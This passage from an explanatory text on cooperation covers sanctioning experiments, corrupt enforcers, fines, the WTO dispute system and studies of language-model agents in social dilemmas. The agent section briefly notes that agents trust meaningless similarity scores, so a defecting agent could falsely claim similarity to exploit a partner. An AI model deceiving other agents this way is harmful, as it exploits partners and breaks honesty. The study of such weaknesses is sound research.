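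In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) tested Sigmund and colleagues' predictions with 238 students in Vienna. The students played 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. In each round, every student chose to play a game with no punishment, peer punishment or pool punishment, or to stay out. They saw how many people in their group had chosen each option and what those people had earned, but not who had done what.

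As in the model, a contribution of 1 became 3 for the other players. Pool punishers paid another 0.5 in advance, and each added 1 to every offender's fine. In nine groups, the pool fined only players who did not contribute. In the other nine, it also fined contributors who did not pay into the pool.

| | Pool fined free riders only | Pool also fined non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on pool punishment | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
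| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Players choosing the pool game, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the pool game, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

When the pool fined only free riders, people who joined the pool game paid for punishment in 54 of 1,149 decisions. When it also fined those who didn't pay for punishment, they paid in 3,155 of 3,174. This strongly supports the prediction that a punishment pool has to fine people who don't pay for it. Three of the nine groups whose pool fined non-payers settled on peer punishment, so it did better there than predicted. Players in those nine groups also earned almost the same on average in the two games, 4.49 with peer punishment and 4.46 with the pool.

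The experiment gave both kinds of punishment ideal conditions. Players could not punish contributors or take revenge, both of which can make peer punishment destructive, and a computer carried out the pool's fines. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded corrupt authorities. Their results therefore show that people will pay for an honest enforcer, but the experiment did not test whether they can keep one honest.

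### Who guards the enforcer

Sigmund and colleagues also left this question open. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that their solution already covers an enforcer who robs the producers. If everyone can see robbery as easily as a failure to punish, the producers can respond to both by ending cooperation. That threat gives the enforcer the strongest possible reason to behave, but it may still not be enough.

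In the example with δ = 0.3 and a = 1, Rose would lose 2.94 if cooperation ended. The four producers receive a total of 20.6 from one another in each round, so she would gain by seizing more than a seventh of it. At δ = 0.9 and the first-best effort, she would lose 72, three times what the producers receive in a round. An enforcer with a long future in the group is therefore much easier to trust. Her last round in office is a problem however long she has served, unless she has something else to lose, such as a pension she would forfeit for misconduct.

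Bribery is harder to prevent. When the producers make the highest effort they can sustain, Rose is indifferent between punishing Bill and letting him off, so even a small bribe could persuade her not to punish. The equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it only ensures that no one can gain by deviating alone. Punishing Bill lowers his and Rose's combined payoff by 5.88, while the end of cooperation would lower it by only 3.88, so both can gain from a bribe even if everyone sees that she let him off and cooperation ends.

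To rule out such a deal, the producers would have to reduce their effort from 2.94 to about 1.53, barely more than the 1.44 that five producers can sustain without an enforcer. A group that expects bribery therefore needs a larger margin than the equilibrium requires, which it could create by giving the enforcer a larger stake in the group's future.

How the enforcer is paid affects that stake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that her benefit could also represent a tax on what the producers create, so that she loses income if they stop working. An enforcer who gets the same salary whether or not the producers work has less to lose. One who is paid from fines may even have a reason to tolerate offences or invent them.

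Several enforcers can also watch each other. In a version of the model where enforcers can punish one another, an enforcer's failure stops production for only one round, during which the others punish her. The group can also arrange enforcers in a hierarchy where each level punishes failures by the level below, and producers threaten to stop working only if the top level fails. Cooperation then survives a dishonest police officer as long as somebody above the officer punishes the misconduct. This protects the group against individual misconduct, but not against enforcers who cover for each other.

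Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their enforcers could be an early state or a mafia, and they leave open when enforcers will form a single organisation. Such an organisation can share information about offenders, but it can also make it harder for members to turn to someone else for protection. The model does not include competition between organisations, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

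The producers can discipline an enforcer only if they find out what she has done. When they see little beyond their own dealings, they learn of her failure only by observing both an offence and the lack of punishment. News of her failure therefore spreads more slowly than news of an ordinary defection does under contagion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that an enforcer can still sustain more cooperation than contagion can if enforcement is effective enough or the producers are patient enough.

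An enforcer can sustain as much cooperation when members see only what happened in their current partners' most recent interactions as when everyone sees everything, provided that the sustainable effort is high enough. If she lets an offender off, the members who meet her next already know, so she starts to lose their cooperation immediately. A group can provide this information by publishing each complaint together with what the enforcer did about it.

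## Combining formal rules with reciprocity

When an enforcer publishes complaints, members can also use them to decide whom to deal with. A defector then faces both a fine and the loss of future cooperation, and these two threats can strengthen or weaken each other.

In the cap game at δ = 0.4, grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation. With a fine of 0.3 for each defection, Bill gains 0.7 instead of 1 by cheating Rose, and he gets 0.7 per round instead of 1 once both are defecting. The minimum δ drops from 0.5 to 0.35, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation at δ = 0.4. Without reciprocity, the fine would have to exceed 1.

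A formal alternative can also destroy cooperation. Suppose δ is 0.6 and Bill and Rose can always turn to a court-enforced contract that is worth 1.6 each per round after legal costs. If Bill cheats, he gains 1 now and then falls back on the contract. He loses 0.4 in each later round, which totals only 0.6 when weighted by δ, so he cheats. Rose foresees this, so they use the contract from the start and get 1.6 each per round. Without the court, Bill would have lost 1.5 in later rounds by cheating, so both would have kept cooperating and getting 2 per round.

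Better monitoring can have a similar effect in a town where managers and workers also depend on each other outside work. Managers may go easy on workers for fear of losing the community's help, and workers may help the community for fear of losing their jobs. In *Employment and Community*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) show that better monitoring can undermine both kinds of cooperation and leave managers and workers worse off.

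### The day-care fine

The best-known case of a fine that backfired comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay behind if parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for four weeks and then had six randomly chosen centres charge parents 10 shekels per child if they arrived more than ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

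| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. If the fine had merely been too small, lateness should have stayed about the same.

One explanation is that the fine showed parents how the owner would respond to lateness. Their contract did not specify a penalty, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The small fine suggested that the owner would do nothing worse. Parents still believed this after the fine ended, so they kept coming late.

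Another explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and once it was introduced, as a service they could buy. This explains the rise in lateness, but not what happened after the fine ended. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

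Lateness may also encourage more lateness. Once one parent is late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent causes little extra trouble. The fine could have moved the centres from having few late parents to having many, and removing it would not move them back. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the information or the norm explained the result.

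*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) found the same pattern in another ten centres. This time lateness rose even further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found more direct evidence for the change in meaning. They paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who didn't do it left a partner with extra work. When defaulters had to compensate the partner, prosocial people performed worse than when defaulters owed nothing, while selfish people performed better, so the average did not change. When the money went to the experimenter instead, prosocial people performed better, because they could no longer think of the payment as buying their way out of the task.

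Paying a fine to the victim avoids wasting money and compensates for mistakes, but it can make defection look like something the defector has fairly paid for. Where cooperation depends heavily on goodwill, it may be safer to pay the fine to someone else.

The day-care result does not apply to all fines. People who imagined being one of the parents said a fine would make them late less often. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught rose. Those drivers already knew that running a red light carried a penalty, so a higher fine could hardly have made them start seeing a favour as a service they could buy.

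### How contracts can reduce voluntary effort

Formal incentives can also change the behaviour of the person who offers them. Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2024), in *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation*, had employers offer workers a wage and ask for an effort between 1 and 20. Each extra unit of effort cost the worker 7 and earned the employer 35. In some versions, the employer could add a fine or a bonus of up to 80, which was enough to make a selfish worker choose an effort of 12, so any effort above that had to be voluntary.

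When paid a simple wage, workers were willing to make more effort than they had to, but not when a contract gave them enough incentive to meet its requirements. Such a contract can work as intended and still achieve only 60% of the possible gain, because an effort of 12 yields a total gain of 343, compared with 567 for an effort of 20.

Voluntary effort also stayed lower after the incentives ended, most of all between people who kept working together. Workers responded to generous wages much as before, but employers offered lower wages. So an employer who introduces fines should check whether managers have become less generous before blaming workers for lower effort.

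Contract terms can also cause resentment. Hoeppner, Freund and Depoorter (2017), in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, suggest that writing damages into a contract provokes retaliation and reduces performance.

### When a conviction leads to ostracism

Formal and informal sanctions reinforce each other when neighbours learn from a court's verdict whom to avoid. In *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, Jackson and Xing (2019) model people who each need one task done per round. In their numerical example, a task costs 1 if people do it for themselves, 0.8 if they exchange tasks with a neighbour and 0.4 if they exchange with a stranger on the market. People can cheat by accepting help and not returning it.

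Neighbours punish a cheat by refusing all further exchanges. On the market, a court fines convicted cheats 0.5, and their neighbours hear of half the convictions. The discount factor is 20/21, so people expect 20 more rounds. The last column of the table assumes that a court costs 0.4 per person if it catches every cheat and proportionally less if it catches fewer.

| Tasks exchanged with neighbours | Share of market cheats the court must catch | Total cost per person per round |
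|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 44% | 0.66 |
| All | No court needed | 0.80 |

When neighbours exchange a fifth of tasks among themselves, their help is worth 0.8 over the later rounds. A convicted cheat is fined 0.5 and has a 50% chance of losing this help, and so loses 0.9 on average. Cheating on the market saves 0.4, so the court needs to catch only 44% of cheats to deter cheating. If the neighbours heard of every conviction, 31% would be enough.

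The combination works only if people still need their neighbours. Below 20%, the neighbours' future help is worth less than the 0.8 that someone saves by cheating one of them, so exchange among neighbours collapses. The court then has to catch 80% of market cheats instead of 44%. The cost of a town's courts could therefore rise suddenly even if the town moves its exchanges to the market gradually.

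Wrongful convictions also weaken the link. Suppose 5% of traders cheat and the court convicts 44% of them. If it also convicts 1% of honest traders, 70% of convicted people are guilty. If it convicts 5% of honest traders, only 32% are guilty, and neighbours have good reason to ignore the verdict. Jackson and Xing show that enforcement can suddenly become much less effective when corruption reaches the point where communities stop ostracising convicted people.

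This is compatible with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result that withdrawing cooperation can weaken an enforcer, because their enforcer depends on the work that such a boycott stops. Jackson and Xing's government catches a given share of cheats as long as society pays for enforcement, and the neighbours shut out only the cheat. A boycott is therefore useful if it targets the offender and leaves the enforcer's income almost unchanged.

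### Rules that groups choose for themselves

Participants may accept a penalty more readily if they have chosen it. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) let groups draw on a shared resource that gave everyone less if it was overused. Some groups allowed members to talk, some allowed them to pay to fine each other, and some allowed both. The table shows how much of the possible gain the groups achieved in games where overuse was most tempting.

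| What the group could do | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that had fines but no agreement ended up worse off than groups with no fines. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose to have fines did best, and they rarely needed to use them. Only a few groups made this choice, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. In a later experiment, Ostrom and other researchers also found that talking worked better than penalties (phys.org, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, 2010).

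People may also choose sanctions by joining a group that has them. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 people, in groups of 12, play a public goods game for 30 rounds. In each round, participants chose between a version with rewards and punishments and one without, and they could see what people earned in each. Many avoided the sanctions at first, but nearly everyone eventually chose the version with them, according to the abstract quoted by Giberson (2006).

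*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table shows last-round results for the original experiment and four of the cities. If everyone contributed fully and nobody used rewards or punishments, each player would earn 52 tokens.

| | Chose sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
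|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The original result was replicated on every measure in five cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings could have been due to chance. These results are better than the average effect of punishment that Alsobay and colleagues found, perhaps because people who disliked sanctions could leave. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about imposing sanctions on people who cannot leave.

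Other experiments have let groups vote on whether to punish through a formal scheme or individually. Many groups chose individual punishment when the formal scheme had a moderate fixed cost, and individual punishment worked surprisingly well. In the standard four-player game, a formal scheme that costs each member 5 tokens per round uses up 20 tokens, as much as five punishment points. A group that needs only one or two points per round is better off without the scheme. When voters could design the formal penalties, they targeted free riders and made the penalties large enough to deter them.

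### Starting with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed forests, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. She found that most of the lasting ones used *graduated sanctions*, which start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence and the number of previous offences. In some Japanese villages, for example, guards could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules, while serious offenders could lose access to the common land.

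Ostrom argued that people in these communities follow the rules as long as most others do. A small fine reminds the offender that the guards are watching and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones complying. A heavy fine for someone who broke a rule in an emergency would mainly cause resentment.

The day-care fine was also small, but parents had no reason to expect anything worse if they kept coming late. A villager who pays a fine in sake knows that the next penalty may be larger and that the village can eventually exclude him.

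Graduated sanctions also protect people who make mistakes. Suppose honest members break a rule by accident in 1% of rounds, and the group suspends a violator only if they also broke the rule in the previous ten rounds. Fewer than 10% of accidental violations would lead to suspension. But a member could deliberately break the rule every eleven rounds and never be suspended, so violations that don't lead to suspension should still carry some penalty.

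### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) combines a formal tribunal with retaliation by its members. Suppose country A breaks its commitments by blocking some of country B's exports. B can bring a case before a panel of trade experts. If A loses and doesn't comply by a deadline, B can ask the WTO for permission to raise trade barriers against A.

The WTO cannot fine A or seize its goods, so this is reciprocity with a formal procedure. The ruling establishes that A broke the rules and that B's response is legitimate, much as a standing rule distinguishes punishing a cheat from cheating. It also limits the size of the response, which reduces the risk of a feud.

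B's retaliation must normally be equivalent to the harm it suffers. Arbitrators estimate how much B would have exported if A had complied by the deadline, and B may block about the same value of A's exports. In 1999, for example, the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million a year of European exports over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, and the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million.

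Equivalent retaliation is a weak deterrent because it doesn't cover the period before the deadline. If A keeps its barrier for ten years and the case takes three, B can retaliate for only seven. A may also value the barrier more than the exports it loses. Europe, for example, kept its beef ban despite years of American tariffs.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a government may break a commitment if it accepts retaliation. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued that allowing this is useful when compliance would harm the government more than it would benefit others. John Jackson, a trade lawyer, argued that the government still has a legal duty to comply.

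Retaliation also works badly for small countries. In 2007 Antigua won the right to retaliate against $21 million a year of trade with the United States, which had restricted online gambling. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection of American intellectual property instead. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting countries sell their retaliation rights to other members. The proposal would have made a bilateral threat multilateral, but the members never adopted it.

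Until 2019, the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose rulings took effect unless every member agreed to reject them. The United States blocked new appointments because it believed the judges had exceeded their powers, so from December 2019 the Appellate Body could not hear new appeals. The last judge's term ended in 2020.

Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. The ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

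The United States raised tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, and China retaliated without waiting for a ruling. Panels later found that both countries had broken the rules, but both appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges, so neither ruling took effect. Without a final ruling, each side can go on describing its own tariffs as a justified response.

Since 2020 the European Union, China and some other members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States has stayed out. A 2021 European law also allows the European Union to retaliate against a government that blocks a ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body.

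The Appellate Body still has no judges in 2026, so the strength of the rules depends on who is in the dispute. Members of the interim arrangement can get a final ruling against each other. In other disputes, the loser can usually block the ruling, and the two sides must rely on bargaining and unauthorised retaliation. When the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners in 2025, many negotiated directly with it.

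### An order of steps for combining the two

1. Find out what already deters defection, including vague fears such as losing a place at the day-care centre. If reciprocity works, use formal rules only where the gain from cheating exceeds the value of the relationship.
2. Check what a defector can fall back on. If a formal contract would replace the relationship after a betrayal, restrict it to dealings that reciprocity cannot protect.
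3. Let the participants discuss the rules and vote on them before anyone can impose a penalty.
4. Announce the whole scale of penalties at the start, from a small first fine to exclusion. If goodwill matters, pay the fines to someone other than the victim.
5. Publish verdicts once wrongful convictions are rare, and say what members may withhold from the offender. Keep the enforcer's income separate from anything they withhold.
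6. Decide in advance what happens if the tribunal cannot act. For example, a ruling could become final if nobody hears the appeal within six months.
7. Try the rules in a few groups first and compare them with similar groups that have no new rules. The day-care centres could not restore the earlier behaviour by cancelling the fine, so a trial in every group at once may be impossible to undo.

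## Choosing a mechanism for language-model agents

The operator of a market for AI agents can pair the same agents repeatedly, publish their records, run a mediator or enforce contracts. Experiments with people cannot show which of these works best for language models, and earlier studies of AI agents mostly tested one mechanism at a time. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, compares several mechanisms using the same models and games.

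### Six models, four games

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four dilemmas, including the cap game and the three-player public goods game with the same payoffs as in the running examples.

In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead, and the same reasoning leads them down to 2. In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides, at the same time, whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if the first doesn't invest and the second doesn't share. If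 the first invests and the second keeps the returns, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing.

Each model had to maximise its own points. The prompts used neutral labels for the moves and did not name the games. The models played under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the models could see or do |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Play the same partners again, and see the last three rounds |
| Reputation− | Meet new partners every round, and see each partner's last three rounds |
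| Reputation+ | The same, but also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, and so on |
| Mediator | Delegate the move to a mediator whose action depends on how many players delegate |
| Contract | Sign an agreement that attaches a payment to each move, binding only if everyone signs |

The first three rely on reciprocity and the last two on enforcement. Under repetition and reputation, the rules set an 80% chance of another round. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, instead of ending games at random. For mediators and contracts, every player proposed one, and the players voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. Every match-up ran three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

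### What theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four kinds of mechanism. If a single-round game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, mediators and contracts can support the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and Reputation+ can do the same if δ is high enough.

The proof for each mechanism uses a form of grim trigger, in which players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. With a contract, for example, the plan is to propose and sign an agreement under which everyone who cooperates receives a payment from each of the other players.

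The theorem assumes that players can see the whole history. For Reputation−, and for records that go back only a few rounds, the proven result is weaker. Cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, but the threats that sustain it may not be credible.

Three visible rounds still give the models enough reason to cooperate. At δ = 0.8, the discounted loss from three rounds without cooperation is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 times the gain from cooperating for one round. In the cap game, a player who defects would lose 1.95 to gain 1. The margin is smallest in the trust game, where the second player would lose 11.7 to gain 10.

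Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The theorem therefore ranks the mechanisms equally and does not show which of them the models will manage to use.

### Where binding arrangements did better

Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate.

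| | Cap game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

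Contracts had the best average, but repetition did almost as well in the cap game and better in the trust game. In four other combinations of δ and visible history tested in the cap game, repetition scored between 0.84 and 0.86, as high as contracts. If two agents will keep meeting and face a simple choice, these results give an operator little reason to add enforcement.

Contracts have the largest advantage in the public goods game, the only one with three players. This fits the theory, since retaliating against a defector in that game also hurts players who cooperated.

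Mediators were less effective with three players than with two. GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate, and in a group of three, one agent that doesn't delegate can undermine cooperation between the other two. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then picked its move at random to stay unpredictable.

The good result for repetition may depend on the prompt. Pal and colleagues found that telling models to maximise their own points made several of them defect even in repeated games. The models in *CoopEval* had the same goal, but their prompt also included a reminder that their moves would be visible to their partners and "may influence their decisions". An operator who leaves out this reminder might see less cooperation.

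The ranking was almost reversed in a fifth game, the *stag hunt*, which the researchers included as a check. Two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag, but one who hunts it alone gets 0, and either can get 3 by hunting hares. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so the players only need confidence in each other. The models averaged 4.96 with Reputation−, 4.89 with Reputation+, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediators and 4.33 with contracts, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. A record of past behaviour therefore seems to be enough when agents need only reassurance. GPT-4o and Qwen3 averaged only 3.53 with contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

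Contracts also move payoff between players, so some players can do badly even when the average is high. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had kept their money. Qwen3 averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got from full cooperation. Both figures are very uncertain, but an operator could guard against such results by capping the payments.

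### Letting successful models spread

Users tend to switch to agents that earn them more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a standard description of selection in which strategies that earn more become more common. Each language model starts with a sixth of the population, and its share grows or shrinks at every step according to its average payoff against the current mix.

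Small differences in earnings compound over the 1,000 steps of the simulation. If one model kept earning 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's would grow by about 1% per step and end up about 22,000 times as large as it started. A model that profits mainly from exploiting weak partners does well at first but loses its advantage as those partners disappear.

| | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
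|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with each other. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3 went from the second-highest payoff at the start of selection to the second-lowest at the end.

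These scores suggest that an operator's choice among the three matters most while the population is still mixed. But the simulation only changes how much weight each measured payoff receives, and the models don't learn, so selection can spread cooperation only if some of them already cooperate with each other. A population that started with other models or proportions could end in universal defection, since that is also an equilibrium.

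The simulation could not cover reputation, because each agent met a changing mix of partners and so had no separate payoff against each model. It is therefore unknown whether selection would have increased cooperation under reputation.

### Why reputation did badly

Under both forms of reputation, many models defected before they had any record to judge. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all except the Gemini models kept their money or undercut their partner 50% to 100% of the time. In later rounds, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They cooperated more with partners who had just cooperated, but still less than with partners who had no history.

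GPT-5.2 classified the reasons the models gave for their moves. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. Reasoning about reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation.

The explanations for these observations are conjectures. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. An agent can read the new payoffs directly from a contract but has to interpret a record. Tewolde also notes that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting each other's histories.

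The lack of a norm probably matters a great deal, because without one, punishing a defector can look like unprovoked defection, as it does with an image score. Reputation+ includes some of the information needed to distinguish the two, but three rounds are too few to determine whether each earlier defection was justified.

A third possibility is that a few unreliable agents spoiled everyone's records, as can happen whenever partners keep changing.

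The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but an operator could do so by comparing two groups of agents. One would receive the same histories with a rule for judging them, such as the standing rule. The other would receive only a good-or-bad label computed by the platform. If the rule is enough to restore cooperation, the agents lacked a norm, but if only the label restores it, they probably had trouble interpreting the record.

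The evidence that longer histories hurt is weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers varied history length only in the cap game, where the average payoffs were as follows.

| Visible rounds | Reputation− | Reputation+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

A record of two rounds worked best, but cooperation did not keep falling as the record got longer. Tewolde and colleagues think the models may handle long histories badly, which would fit the decline that Liu and colleagues found when models were given more past rounds.

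It is also unclear whether information about partners' partners does harm. In the cap game, the two forms of reputation had the same average payoff, 1.44, across the five combinations of δ and history tested. Nearly two-thirds of the overall gap between them comes from the trust game.

Under Reputation−, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 when δ, the chance of another round, rose from 0.7 to 0.9. This is harder to explain, because players with more to lose should cooperate more. Under repetition, δ made little difference, which is less surprising because all three values tested (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) lie above 2/3, where cooperation in the cap game is already risk dominant.

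### Which models wrote poor contracts

An agent may understand a good contract but be unable to write one, so Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each proposed contract would make cooperation an equilibrium, or even weakly dominant, once in force.

In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant. The figure was 81% in the cap game, because Qwen3's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium but not weakly dominant. Claude's contracts had the same weakness in the traveller's dilemma. The trust game was the hardest: Claude's contracts worked 83% of the time, and the other models' only 50% to 67%.

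The payoffs help explain why the trust game is difficult. The second player gets 10 more by keeping the returns of an investment than by sharing them, so a contract must shift the payoffs by more than 10 in favor of sharing. A shift of 5 would be more than enough in the cap game, but here the second player would still get 15 by keeping the returns and only 10 by sharing them.

GPT-4o and Qwen3 were the weakest at designing mediators for the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were the weakest for the public goods game. In the cap game and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium.

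Poor proposals did limited harm because the group needed only one good proposal. If each of two players has a 60% chance of proposing a workable contract, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. The players must then recognise it, and in most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won unanimous approval in 70% to 90% of votes. Players nearly always signed the winning contract, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 did not reliably delegate to the winning mediator. This difference explains much of contracts' lead over mediators before selection.

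Operators can avoid bad drafting by the models if they write the contract themselves. *CoopEval* did not test operator-written contracts, so its scores for contracts depend on both how well binding payments work and how well the models design them.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

Two agents that run on the same model may cooperate even if they won't interact again and nobody enforces cooperation. If Bill knew that Rose would always make the same choice as he did, they would get 2 each if he cooperated and 1 each if he defected, so he would have reason to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about this argument. Under *evidential decision theory*, Bill should treat his choice as evidence about Rose's and therefore cooperate, while under *causal decision theory* he should defect because his choice cannot affect hers.

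Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the evidential argument into a condition on similarity. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and Bill believes that if he switches to defecting, Rose will switch too with probability b. He then expects bP + (1 − b)T from defecting, so he has no reason to switch if

b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is also the formula for the lowest δ at which grim trigger works, so the threshold is again 1/2 in the cap game and matches grim trigger's in the public goods game. Under grim trigger, a defection leads to mutual defection later, with weight δ, whereas here it coincides with mutual defection now, with probability b. An important difference is that mutual defection in the cap game is no longer stable when b is above 1/2, since a player who switches to cooperating expects 2b, which is more than 1.

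Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X from 0 to 100, and asked each model ten times at every level.

| Model | Cooperation in the cap game |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Never at 0%; always from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a similarity of 80%, then falls back to zero |
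| GPT-5.4 mini | Never, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every level |

The six models in the first row behaved roughly as the formula predicts. With payoffs that set the threshold at 0.2 or 0.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10% to 30%. But theory doesn't explain the results of the three-player public goods game, where the threshold is also 1/2 but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time and Claude did not cooperate at all.

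The main danger is that agents may trust a meaningless similarity score. Gemini and Claude cooperated when the score was high, even after being told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent that never cooperates could therefore claim to be similar to its partner and get a payoff of 3 while the partner gets 0.

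Scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When five of the models played each other with a score based on how often they agreed about moral dilemmas, they averaged 1.73 in the cap game. With a score based on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers differed widely, they averaged 1.02. When the models themselves judged how similar they were to each other, the averages ranged from 1.40 to 1.80.

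Kundu and colleagues rank the best of the agreement scores second among all mechanisms, just above mediators, but they compare results from the cap game alone with *CoopEval* averages over four games, most of them harder. In the cap game, repetition gave 1.77, mediators 1.83 and contracts 1.84, so most forms of similarity signalling did worse than all three. The two experiments also used different models. Similarity signalling is worth considering when agents meet only once and nobody can enforce a contract, but only if someone trustworthy computes the score from behaviour in comparable decisions.

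### How far the ranking carries

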